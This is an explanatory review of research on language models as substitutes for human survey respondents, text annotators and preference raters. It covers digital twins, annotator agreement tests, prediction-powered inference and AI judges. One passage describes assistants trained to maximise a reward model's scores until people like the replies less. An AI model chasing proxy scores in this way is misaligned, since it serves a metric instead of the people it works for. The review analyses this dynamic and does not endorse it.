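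Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found the same pattern with six other models. On 17 tasks from Twin-2K-500, accuracy ranged from 68 to 72 percent, but most correlations across people were below 0.30. Correlations within each person were much higher.

### Different questions

The measures explain only part of the disagreement. On survey questions with ordered answers, Park and colleagues' twins reached a correlation across people of 0.57 when given interviews and 0.64 when given both interviews and survey answers. These figures are estimates for the attitudes behind the answers and tend to be higher than ordinary correlations, but they are still far above 0.20.

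The newer model is unlikely to be the main reason. Compared with demographic traits, interviews improved accuracy about as much for GPT-4o (9.4 points) as for Claude Opus 5.5 (9.0 points), and stronger models did not fix the twins' poor performance in the mega-study.

The difference in questions probably matters more. The General Social Survey asks about facts and long-held attitudes, and even without the 27 questions, participants had stated the answers to about one question in ten in their interviews and implied the answers to another three in ten. In some conditions, the twins also received answers to neighboring survey questions. When predicting someone's view of premarital sex, for example, the model had their view of sex between teenagers. In the mega-study, people reacted to new articles, products and situations, and their profiles contained less information relevant to those reactions.

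To test how much useful information the profiles contained, Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model, based on decision trees, on other participants' answers to each new question. Even with 650 of these answers, its predictions correlated with people's answers at less than 0.29. The twins' correlation is therefore low both because the profiles contain limited information and because the language model doesn't fully use it. People's inconsistency also limits how accurate any twin can be. In the economic games, participants' own choices two weeks apart correlated at only 0.44.

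Both studies led to similar estimates of how many people's answers to a new question a decision-tree model needs to match the twins. In the mega-study, a model trained on about 180 answers matched the twins' correlation, though about 75 were enough to match their accuracy. In the data of Park and colleagues, such a model needed about 200 answers to match the interview twins' accuracy. A company that already has detailed profiles of its customers could therefore ask 200 of them the new question and predict the rest about as well without a language model. Twins are more useful when nobody has answered the question yet.

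### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which their twins misrepresented people. Park and colleagues later looked for similar problems in their own simulations, which used both interviews and survey answers.

| Distortion | Twins in the mega-study | Simulations with interviews and surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient individuation | Closer to a generic model than to the person | Match the person on 73% of answers and a generic model on 64% |
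| Stereotyping | Closer to a demographic persona than to the person | Match the person slightly more often than a demographic persona |
| Representation bias | More accurate for richer, more educated and politically moderate people | Gap between education groups of 2.7 points, down from 6.9 with demographics alone |
| Ideological bias | Too favorable toward both people and technology | Almost no liberal or conservative lean |
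| Hyper-rationality | Too knowledgeable and consistent | No improvement over demographics alone |

Good predictions vary less than real answers, so even an ideal twin could show the first two distortions to some degree. Peng and colleagues also found a smaller spread among twins for 154 of the 164 outcomes, which is partly to be expected. But the simulations with interviews and surveys show that a twin can be closer to its person than to a generic model, at least on familiar survey questions.

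The ideological results are not directly comparable. In the mega-study, twins reported more trust in other people than their human counterparts did, and rated algorithmic hiring as more acceptable and targeted advertising as less intrusive. Park and colleagues tested for a partisan lean, and a simulation could show none while still giving answers more favorable to technology than those of the people it simulates.

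Hyper-rationality is the only distortion that appears in both studies with no sign of improvement. For example, when people see a number before estimating a quantity, their guesses usually drift toward it. Zhang and Ma report that twins run on Qwen 2.5 Max still gave the correct count of African countries, 54, in 99.95 percent of cases after being shown such a number.

Twins can still reproduce a human bias if it is famous enough. People often stay with a preselected option, and the twins in the mega-study showed this bias strongly in a classic experiment but not in a new one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned the classic result from its training text. A company that tests twins only on textbook experiments could therefore misjudge how they will react to its own product.

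### Personality scores that mean something else

A twin can match a person's personality score without matching their answers to individual questions. Suppose two questions measure openness on a scale from 1 to 5, one about art and one about abstract ideas. A woman who loves art but dislikes abstract ideas answers 5 and 1, and her twin answers 3 to both. Both average 3, but the twin's answers show neither her love of art nor her dislike of abstract ideas.

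Zhang and Ma tested whether personality scores have the same structure in digital twins and people. Psychologists call this measurement invariance, and it has several levels. At the first level, the questions must fall into the same groups, one for each of the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. At the next level, each question must also be as strongly related to its trait in twins as in people.

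On one personality questionnaire, Gemma-4-31B-it reproduced the five groups whatever information it received about the person. The three other models did so only with some kinds of information. With the other kinds, the researchers had to drop questions, often ones about openness. None of the models passed the second test. More than half of the questions differed between the people and their twins in how closely they were tied to their trait, and the ties were often stronger among the twins. On a second questionnaire, fewer than half differed, but even the human answers did not form five clean groups.

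These differences matter for research that treats twins' scores as measurements of people. If a study finds that open-minded twins are more willing to try a new product, the link may come from what the model associates with openness. Zhang and Ma used some real answers to correct each question's average error, which removed most of the difference in average scores. The correction hardly changed the correlations across people, because adding the same number to everyone's answer does not change who scores higher.

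### Relevant information about a person

The relevance of the information matters more than its length. Zhang and Ma gave models either everything known about a person or only the answers most closely related to the Big Five, and the smaller selection worked nearly as well. In the mega-study, a summary one tenth as long as the full profile gave very similar results.

When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80 percent of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. The remaining fifth came from all parts of a long conversation, so this does not show that a 24-minute interview would do as well as a two-hour one. A model that received only a bullet-point summary of the interview scored 68.7 percent, so the twins' accuracy hardly depends on how people worded their answers. Twins based on a short paragraph that participants wrote about themselves were no more accurate than twins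 based on a list of demographic traits.

Interviews were better than earlier survey answers for predicting responses about work, family background, religion, class and well-being, but worse for predicting attitudes. For a poll on congestion charges, a few questions about driving, public transport and local taxes might therefore help more than a life story. An interview costs more (participants received $60 for the interview and first round of tests), but it can cover topics the firm has not yet thought to ask about.

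The interviews were useful only with a language model. When Park and colleagues converted the transcripts into lists of numbers and gave them to a decision-tree model, it scored 61.6 percent, no better than it did with demographic traits. A language model can infer that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work, even if the student never mentions one.

Neither interviews nor surveys helped predict choices in the economic games. In one game, participants divided $5 between themselves and a stranger. No participant said in the interview how they would play, and the model found a basis for inferring it in only about 5 percent of cases. On average, predicting the typical choice for everyone was as accurate as using any of the twins. Park and colleagues suggest adding records of what people do, such as their everyday computer use, which might reveal habits that people do not describe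 in an interview.

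## Language models as text annotators

A model that annotates text receives a text and a codebook, the written rules for sorting texts into categories, and returns a label. Unlike a digital twin, it usually has no persona. Suppose the polling firm also asks people to explain their view of congestion charges in their own words and gets 10,000 replies. Someone has to read each reply and mark whether it mentions cost, traffic or clean air.

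Many social scientists now favor using language models to annotate text. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, reviewed 93 papers on the practice and found that 85 recommended it, at least under some conditions. More than half of those 85 did not address validating the labels.

### ChatGPT and the crowd workers

*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) is the best-known early test. It used 6,183 tweets and news articles, most of them about content moderation (how social media platforms decide which posts to remove). The tasks were to judge whether a text was relevant, which of six topics it covered, where it stood on a US internet law, whether it presented moderation as a problem or a solution, and which of 14 policy frames it used. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, got the same instructions as workers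 on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform MTurk.

Three trained political science students provided the reference labels. An answer counted as correct if it matched a label that two students agreed on, and the researchers excluded texts on which the students disagreed. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowd workers on average. Its accuracy on the relevance tasks, which had only two options, ranged from 59 to 83 percent. It was lowest on tweets posted in January 2023, which the researchers had added in case ChatGPT remembered the older ones. They attributed the low accuracy mainly to the lack of examples in the prompt. Because the students' labels defined the correct answers, this test could not have shown that ChatGPT was more accurate than the students.

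Gilardi and colleagues also found that two crowd workers gave a text the same label 56 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for two students and 91 percent for two runs of ChatGPT, or 97 percent at a lower temperature. But two runs of one model are more like one student labeling the texts twice than like two students. Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, since a program that marked every tweet as relevant would agree with itself 100 percent of the time. The difference in cost was clearer, with labels from ChatGPT costing less than a third of a cent each, about one thirtieth of the price on MTurk.

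### Later comparisons with crowd workers and experts

Some labels have a correct answer that doesn't depend on annotators' judgment, so a model can be more accurate than expert annotators. A politician's party, for example, is on record. Törnberg (2024), in *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, had GPT-4 identify politicians' party affiliation from a single social media message, using data from 11 countries. GPT-4 was more accurate than experts, crowd workers and conventional classifiers.

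Most codebooks have no such record to check against. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, therefore tested whether models agree with people as often as people agree with each other. They took one yes/no category from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts per study. Thirteen models, 165 crowd workers and the three researchers themselves, all PhD students, labeled the texts with identical codebooks. Except for one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the PhD students about as often as the students agreed with each other. The crowd workers agreed with the students much less often.

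The models also disagreed with one another mostly on the texts that divided the students, and clarifying a vague codebook raised agreement both among people and between people and models. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and rules, so researchers should not automatically prefer a human label when it differs from a model's. The study's design may have helped the models a little, because GPT-5.5 helped write the codebooks and the students did not have the discussion of difficult cases that coding teams often hold before they start. A further check with three original, more detailed codebooks gave similar results.

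Models do less well at some specialized tasks. One is named entity recognition, which means marking every name of a person, place or organization in a text. *Universal NER v2* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on 19 datasets in many languages and found that their labels fell short of human quality. Some models marked too many names and others too few. These were mostly cheaper models, and the researchers expect better prompts to help. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), people and models labeled evaluative language using a linguistic theory called Appraisal. Agreement was too low to rely on either set of labels, and the human annotators were not native speakers of English.

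Language models can sometimes handle longer texts. In *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding* (American Journal of Political Science, 2026), models read whole party manifestos, summarized them, and scored the parties on six policy dimensions, such as immigration. The results were better than the researchers expected.

Experts may be most useful where models disagree. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), models revised a codebook using a small amount of expert feedback on such cases, and the revised codebook worked better than one that experts had written by hand. The polling firm could similarly run several models on the replies and read those on which the models disagree, though this would miss mistakes that all the models share.

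### Judgments on which people legitimately differ

Some labels, such as whether a reply mentions cost, have a correct answer except in some borderline cases, while others, such as whether a joke is offensive, depend on who hears it. Researchers often measure agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance. In two politeness datasets that Baumann and colleagues used, five people rated each text, and alpha was only 0.26 and 0.38.

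Suppose six of ten annotators find a joke harmless and four find it offensive. Researchers usually store only the majority label, "harmless", and score models against it. The reference labels then omit the disagreement, and a model that always predicts the majority label is scored as perfectly accurate. If those four are the only annotators from the group the joke is about, the label also hides that every annotator from that group found it offensive.

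Adding personas does not reliably bring the other views back. In *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025), Llama 2 labeled text for hate speech and offensive language while taking on various personas, which did not correspond to individual human annotators. On one dataset, its labels for individual personas leaned toward "abusive", while the human labels leaned the other way. Llama 2 is an old model, so newer ones may do better.

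### The alternative annotator test

As with survey answers, a model's accuracy on labels means little without a human benchmark. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure that gives a yes or no answer to whether a model may replace human annotators:

1. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen texts.
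2. The researcher sets one person aside, say Anna, and checks for each text how many of the other people's labels Anna matches and how many the model matches.
3. The researcher computes the share of texts on which the model matches the others at least as well as Anna does, and the share on which Anna matches them at least as well as the model. Ties count toward both shares.
4. A significance test checks whether the model's share is greater than Anna's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects how much cheaper the model is. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
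5. The researcher repeats this for every person and corrects for running several tests. If the model wins against at least half of the people, it passes.

In an invented example, Anna and the model tie on 70 of 100 texts, Anna does better on 16, and the model does better on 14. Anna's share is 0.86 and the model's is 0.84. If Anna is an expert, the allowance is 0.2 and the model wins (p = 0.001). If she is a crowd worker, the allowance is 0.1 and the model doesn't win on the same labels (p = 0.07). A pass therefore means that the model is probably not much worse than a person, rather than equally good, and the allowed gap depends on what the person costs.

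Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six models and ten datasets. The table shows the share of human annotators that each of two models beat when the prompt included no example answers.

| Task | Human annotators | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing of climate articles | 4 skilled | 100% | 100% |
| Sentiment in restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 90% | 90% |
| Type of link between two words | 8 crowd workers | 50% | 50% |
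| Quality of written prompts | 13 skilled | 8% | 69% |
| Features of skin lesions in images | 6 skilled | 100% | 0% |
| Describing abstract figures | 50 crowd workers | 8% | 20% |

No model was best on every dataset, and results varied even within a dataset. On the skin lesions, all the models that could read images passed for color but had trouble with shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetrical. With the best prompting method, at least one model passed on every dataset but one of the ten, a comparison of conversations with AI systems. Newer models would presumably pass more often, but passing on one task is weak evidence that a model will pass on another.

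The test does not suit judgments on which people legitimately differ. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal annotator under their method always gives the majority label, so the method does not reward a model for representing a minority view. A model is also unlikely to pass when people disagree a lot, because there is no stable view for it to match. The researchers consider such failures useful because they may reveal a bad codebook, and they suggest modified versions of the test for subjective tasks.

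The original test also requires the same people to label all the texts, which crowd workers rarely do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes all three researchers who developed the original test, removes this requirement. Its method repeatedly draws a panel of, for example, three human labels for each text, replaces one of them with the model's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The model passes if the replacement raises disagreement (1 minus alpha) by significantly less than 10 percent. If alpha is 0.80 among people, it must stay above 0.78 after the replacement.

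Omar and colleagues ran this test on 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 35 percent. The pass rate rose to 47 percent when the researchers picked the best of several prompting methods for each model and dataset, but trying several methods also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. The result depended mainly on the task. The rule is lenient when people barely agree. At an alpha of 0.20, the lowest at which Omar and colleagues recommend the test, the limit is 0.12, so a model could reduce agreement by more than a third and still pass. They also warn that a model can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of annotators, and propose testing each group separately.

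### From wrong labels to wrong conclusions

A model can pass such tests and still bias a study's results. Suppose 20 percent of the replies about congestion charges are ambiguous. People label each of these "mentions cost" half the time, while the model always does. On these replies, the model agrees with any one person half the time, as often as two people agree with each other. But its estimate of how many replies mention cost will be 10 percentage points higher than theirs.

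Comparisons between groups can go wrong in the same way. Suppose 30 percent of replies from both Democrats and Republicans mention cost, and a model correctly labels 95 percent of 1,000 replies from each party. If all of its errors for Democrats are false alarms and all of its errors for Republicans are omissions, the estimates will be 35 percent for Democrats and 25 percent for Republicans. This 10-point difference is highly statistically significant, even though the parties mention cost equally often. If the error rates are the same in both groups, the errors tend to shrink real differences instead.

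Baumann and colleagues measured how often such errors change a conclusion. They collected 37 annotation tasks from 21 datasets and had 18 models label the texts with at least five prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the human labels and again with each set of model labels. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones.

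| Compared with the human labels | GPT-4o | Smallest Llama model | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows an effect where there was none | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| Misses an effect | 32% | 59% | 93% |
| Reverses an effect | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31% | 50% | 53% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without an effect in the human labels. GPT-4o had the lowest risk of the 18 models. Even when it correctly found an effect, its estimate was within 10 percent of the true size in only 2.7 percent of cases.

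Accurate labels did not guarantee correct conclusions. On one task, some combinations of model and prompt scored 93 percent on a standard accuracy measure but still led to wrong conclusions half the time. The risk of a wrong conclusion varied by task, from about 5 percent for detecting humor to over 65 percent for some ideology and framing tasks. Whether a prompt was detailed or contained examples explained very little of the variation.

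Researchers can also cheat easily by choosing the model and prompt that give the result they want. At least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant effect for 94 percent of the hypotheses with no effect in the human labels, and a significant effect in the opposite direction for 68 percent of the real effects. Even among the seven best models, at least one combination produced a false effect in about 70 percent of cases. Readers who see only the final labels cannot tell how many prompts the researcher tried, so Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried.

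The 31 percent figure overstates how often a careful researcher would be misled about something important. It includes cases where the human labels give p = 0.04 and the model's give p = 0.06, and errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold. A second team of human coders would also change some of these borderline results. About half of the hypotheses compared texts with and without some keyword, which may not be what researchers usually study. The models, none newer than early 2025, had to answer in at most 20 tokens, which left no room for reasoning. But wrong conclusions remained common even far from the threshold.

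### Prediction-powered inference

Instead of deciding whether a model is good enough to replace people, researchers can measure its average error on a small human sample and subtract it. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a general method for this in *Science* in 2023, called prediction-powered inference. It works for text labels as well as survey answers, and its simplest form is:

> Estimate = average of all simulated answers + average of (human answer − simulated answer) in a paired sample

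Suppose the polling firm simulates 10,000 people with personas drawn at random from the population, and 60 percent of the simulated people support the congestion charge. The firm also surveys 400 randomly chosen real people and uses the model to predict each person's answer. In 14 percent of these pairs, the person's answer is no and the model's is yes. In 6 percent, the reverse is true. So the answers differ in 20 percent of the pairs, and the average difference, human minus model, is 0.06 − 0.14 = −0.08. The corrected estimate of support is 0.60 − 0.08 = 0.52.

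The standard error combines the uncertainty of both parts:

> SE² = 0.60 × 0.40 / 10,000 + (0.20 − 0.08²) / 400 = 0.000024 + 0.000484 = 0.000508

This gives a standard error of about 0.0225, compared with √(0.52 × 0.48 / 400), or about 0.0250, for the 400 human answers alone. The number of people needed is inversely proportional to the square of the standard error, so the estimate is now as precise as one from about 490 human answers alone.

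The gain comes from correcting for chance imbalances in the human sample. Suppose the 400 people happen to include too many bus riders, and 55 percent of them support the charge. Because the personas include who rides the bus, the model predicts 63 percent support in this sample, compared with 60 percent among the 10,000. The difference between the human answers and the model's predictions is still −0.08, so the estimate remains 52 percent instead of rising to 55.

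The model's bias doesn't distort the estimate, because the firm uses the human sample to measure and correct it. If the model were 30 points too high for everyone, the correction would be 30 points larger. The standard error depends on how much the model's error varies from person to person. If 30 percent of the pairs disagreed instead of 20, with the same average difference, the standard error would be 0.0275, and the firm would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the model. The model helps only when fewer than about 25 percent of the pairs disagree. Later versions of the method avoid this loss of precision by giving the simulated answers a weight, usually between 0 and 1, that makes the standard error as small as possible. In the original example, a weight of about 0.6 would make the estimate from 400 people about as precise as one from 615 people without the model.

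All of this assumes that the human sample is random and comes from the same population as the personas. If the 400 are volunteers from an online panel, the model may be 8 points too high for them but 20 points too high for everyone else. The estimate would then be badly wrong, and the standard error would not reflect this. Similarly, in annotation, a researcher who has people check only the texts that look difficult will measure an error that doesn't apply to the easy ones. She can check more of the difficult texts as long as every text has a known chance of being selected and the calculation accounts for those chances.

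Baumann and colleagues tested two corrections of this kind on their hypotheses. Both brought the false positive rate down to about the intended level, but they increased the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Some of this increase is unavoidable, because the comparison was with human labels for the whole dataset, often thousands of texts, and a correction based on a few hundred labels cannot detect every effect that thousands would reveal. Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones, without a correction, left the false positive rate at 30 to 40 percent. Using only 100 human labels and no model gave a false positive rate of about 10 percent.

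### Corrected surveys and experiments

How much the method helps a real survey depends on how well the model predicts individuals. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, give an approximate formula for well-calibrated predictions and a very large simulated sample:

> Effective sample size = n / (1 − R²)

Here n is the number of human respondents and R² is the share of the variance in their answers that the predictions explain. The human and simulated answers in the congestion charge example have a high correlation, about 0.6. At the correlation of 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found for digital twins, the gain would be only 4 percent.

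Wei and Zhu applied the method to 37 opinion questions from the 2022 General Social Survey and 46 health questions from a 2017 national health survey. They used traits such as age, education, occupation and income to predict answers for the respondents and for more than three million people in Census Bureau data. The table shows the average gain in effective sample size when estimating the overall average.

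| Source of the predictions | Health questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical models trained on earlier surveys | 12.2% | 7.5% |
| Statistical models trained on the same survey | 9.8% | 6.5% |
| Best language model | 2.6% | 2.8% |

On the General Social Survey, with its 3,544 respondents, a gain of 2.8 percent is equivalent to about 100 extra interviews. The gains were usually smaller for differences between groups. Language models were more competitive when few human answers were available for training. GPT-5-mini predicted people's ratings of their own health about as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 answers, but this was one of the easiest questions to predict. For a new question about congestion charges, the firm would have to use its own sample to check how well the model predicts.

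Wei and Zhu stress that the method does not correct for people who refused to take the survey, and that the correction becomes unreliable for very small groups. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, address the problem of small groups for ratings of politeness and offensiveness. They estimate how each demographic group rates the texts, instead of a single correct label, and collect more human ratings from the groups that the model predicts worst. This gave better estimates for those groups than spreading the same number of ratings evenly.

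Jiang and Liu (2026), in *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, use human answers to correct a language model's predictions of how individuals will respond. They ask the model the same question many times, then train a second, smaller model to predict the human answer from all the replies, including how much they vary. On two survey datasets, this cut the prediction error by about a quarter compared with the uncorrected model. The method does not give a population estimate with a valid margin of error.

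Random assignment makes corrections safer in experiments. Suppose the firm predicts every participant's support for the congestion charge from their persona, then shows a random half of them the message about buses. It can subtract each prediction from the person's actual answer and compare the average difference in the two groups. Because assignment is random, the predictions are equally wrong in both groups on average, so even useless predictions do not bias the estimated effect. Good predictions make the effect easier to detect by removing some of the variation between people. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) develops a method of this kind that makes no assumption about how good the predictions are.

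Researchers can also collect answers from only some of the participants and use predictions for all of them. Broska, Howes and van Loon called this combination of human and simulated answers a "mixed subjects design" in 2025. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* extends the design to randomized experiments. It provides estimates of the average effect that are unbiased even in small samples, and software for dividing a budget between people and predictions. The name is slightly misleading, because the simulated answers do not count as extra subjects and the estimate still describes the effect on people.

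There is limited evidence on how much precision experiments gain from language model predictions in practice. *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025) reports higher precision than a standard adjustment for participants' traits, but its evidence comes from simulations based on a single trial. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) applied a simple regression adjustment to data from a technology platform. The company had measured the same outcome for each user before the experiment, and the language model's predictions added little further precision.

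## AI judges of what people prefer

Developers of AI assistants often need to know which of two replies people would prefer, and there is no codebook for deciding this. They can pay raters to compare the replies or use an AI judge, a language model that makes the comparison.

### AlpacaFarm's thirteen simulated raters

Research on how assistants learn from human feedback requires thousands of comparisons. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) simulated the raters so that researchers could test training methods cheaply and repeat only the best ones with real people. With a single well-chosen prompt, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three crowd workers 68 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for another crowd worker.

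That judge was still a poor stand-in for people because it was too consistent. When the researchers trained a reward model on human labels and then trained assistants to score highly on it, people at first liked the replies more as the scores rose. After a point, the scores kept rising but people liked the replies less, because the reward model only approximated their preferences. This decline never appeared with labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, so a researcher who relied on those labels would have trained the assistant for too long.

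Dubois and colleagues suspected that noise in human labels causes the decline by making the reward model worse. They created 13 simulated raters by varying the model, the prompt format, the examples and the number of comparisons per prompt. They also reversed a random 25 percent of the labels used for training. These reversals weaken a preference without changing its direction. If 80 percent of the simulated raters prefer reply A, the share of labels for A falls to 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65 percent.

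The researchers measured variability by how often one label differed from the majority of three others. The rate was 35 percent for people, 10 percent for the single GPT-4 prompt, 26 percent for the 13 raters and 43 percent after the reversals. With the more variable labels, the decline appeared in the simulation too.

The main test was whether training methods ranked in the same order under simulated and human feedback. The researchers trained and evaluated the methods once with simulated raters and once with people, and the rank correlation was 0.98. This figure includes models they had not trained, such as GPT-4, some of which were easy to rank. Without those, the correlation was 0.94. The win rates matched less closely. In comparisons with a fixed reference model, simulated raters preferred ChatGPT 61 percent of the time and the best newly trained model 47 percent of the time. People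 preferred ChatGPT 53 percent of the time and the newly trained model 55 percent.

A thousand human comparisons cost $300. The simulated ones cost $6 for training and $12 for evaluation.

### Agreement with human raters

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports agreement figures that later work often cites. MT-Bench consists of 80 two-part questions on topics from writing to math. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared six models' answers. When ties were left out, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85 percent of the time, and two human raters agreed with each other 81 percent of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66 and 63 percent.

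The 85 percent figure excludes more than a third of the votes, including those on every pair where GPT-4 changed its choice when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. Agreement also varied with the models being compared, from about 70 percent for the most similar to almost 100 percent for the most different. A developer choosing between two versions of the same assistant should expect agreement near the lower end of that range.

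Current judges agree closely with people when they apply set criteria. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol graded whether answers recalled the required facts and agreed with human graders 90 to 93 percent of the time. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge looking for violations of a written rubric agreed with people 87 percent of the time, almost as often as people agreed with one another (89 percent).

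People's preferences are harder for AI judges to predict. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of replies from 17 datasets. On held-out test pairs without ties, the judges matched the reference labels 66.5 percent of the time on average, where guessing would give 50 percent. The average includes some very small models, and only nine of the datasets have human labels, so a strong judge may match people more often. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested eight judges on replies containing advertising, using comparisons in which people could also choose a tie. A majority vote of all eight judges scored only 48 to 50 percent, while a small model trained on human preferences scored 51 to 56 percent.

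In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people and AI judges compared ideas for research projects. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with a person 64 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 did 65 percent of the time, while two people agreed with each other 44 percent of the time. When two people disagreed, usually one of them had called a tie. They chose opposite winners in 10 percent of cases, the same rate as between GPT-5.6 Sol and a person.

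A judge can also seem to agree with people more than people agree with one another because researchers compare it with the majority view rather than with individuals. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini matched the majority view on which argument was better 72 percent of the time, while two people agreed 56 percent of the time. But a majority is more predictable than a person, as *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) warns. Suppose each rater has a 70 percent chance of preferring argument A. Two raters then agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent of the time. A judge that always picks A matches a single rater 70 percent of the time and the majority of three raters 78 percent of the time. *STATe-of-Thoughts* also reports a good result on the alternative annotator test, which avoids this problem.

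Judges often disagree because they weight qualities differently. Cao and colleagues had their judges compare each pair of replies on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. Even when two judges preferred different replies, they agreed on 86 percent of the attribute comparisons, excluding two judges whose choices depended heavily on the order of the replies. Agreement was only around 65 percent on factual accuracy and on whether the final answer was correct.

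Seven human raters showed the same pattern in a small test. In one case, they compared two replies to a question about which type of stand mixer to buy. All seven found one reply more concise and the other more vivid, but three preferred the concise one, three preferred the vivid one and one had no preference.

Cao and colleagues then kept each judge's attribute comparisons but learned new weights for them from each dataset's reference labels. Average agreement rose from 66.5 to 72.0 percent, though the gain was 4 points without one dataset whose replies differed clearly in style. On the three datasets where they varied the number of labels, a few hundred were enough for most of the gain.

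### Scores from comparisons

Most of the judges in these tests are prompted judges, which read a request and two replies and name the better one. A developer can change a prompted judge's criteria by rewriting the prompt. *JudgeBench* (2024) explains that a reward model scores each reply separately. Its criteria come from the comparisons it was trained on, so a developer can change them only by changing those comparisons.

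To turn comparisons into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

> P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose a user asks an assistant to explain congestion charges. Reply A is detailed and scores 1.9, and reply B is short and scores 1.5. The difference is 0.4, so the probability that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−0.4), or about 60 percent. Scores of 11.9 and 11.5 would give the same probability, and equal scores would give 50 percent.

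In training, the developer adjusts the reward model so that the probabilities fit the raters' choices. If 60 of 100 raters prefer A, the average loss is:

> Loss = −0.6 ln P − 0.4 ln(1 − P)

This cross-entropy loss is lowest when P is 0.6. The difference between the scores is then ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.405. So far, the scores still contain the minority's view, because we can calculate from this difference that 40 percent of raters prefer the short reply.

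### From a 60/40 split to one answer

The minority's preference has no effect when a system uses the scores to choose a reply. In best-of-n sampling, an assistant writes several replies and returns the one with the highest score. If A scores higher than B, it returns A every time, whether 99 percent of raters or a smaller majority prefer A. A prompted judge that names one winner per pair discards the size of the majority even earlier.

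Training an assistant to earn high scores has nearly the same effect. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, and its weight, β, determines how much of the minority's choice survives. With ideal training, the odds of producing A rather than B become:

> New odds = original odds × e^((s(A) − s(B)) / β)

Suppose the original model produces the two replies equally often. With β = 1, the odds of the detailed reply become e^0.405 = 1.5, so the assistant gives it 60 percent of the time, matching the raters. With β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the assistant gives the detailed reply 98 percent of the time. An even weaker penalty brings this closer to 100 percent.

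The single score also doesn't show why 40 percent of judgments favor short replies. Every rater might prefer them 40 percent of the time, or 40 percent of raters might always prefer them. The comparisons give the same scores in both cases, but in the second, the same people get the reply they don't want every time. To serve them, the system would need to know something about the user.

Training a model on everyone's combined preferences may lose little in practice, at least on average. PRISM is a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated models' replies to their own requests. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one small model on everyone's combined preferences (the pooled model) and another that also learned a separate adjustment for each rater (the personalized model). Two years after the original study, 530 of the raters compared these models with two others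 without knowing which was which. They preferred the personalized model's first reply in 31.8 percent of trials and the pooled model's in 28.5 percent. After longer conversations, the two models' ratings differed by only 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that most users share many preferences. The pooled model may also have learned which kind of reply suits which kind of request, which would help minorities who ask about different things. But a small average difference can hide a large loss for a few people.

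### Position, length and the judge's own writing

**Position.** To test whether the order of two replies affects a judge's verdict, researchers show it the pair in both orders. Zheng and colleagues did this with pairs of very similar answers. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65 percent of the time, and an early Claude model did so 24 percent of the time. When the verdicts differed, it was usually because the model favored whichever answer came first. In a less extreme test, which compared research ideas on novelty, feasibility and expected effectiveness, GPT-5.6 Sol was consistent in at least 89 percent of comparisons and Claude Opus 4.8 in at least 80 percent.

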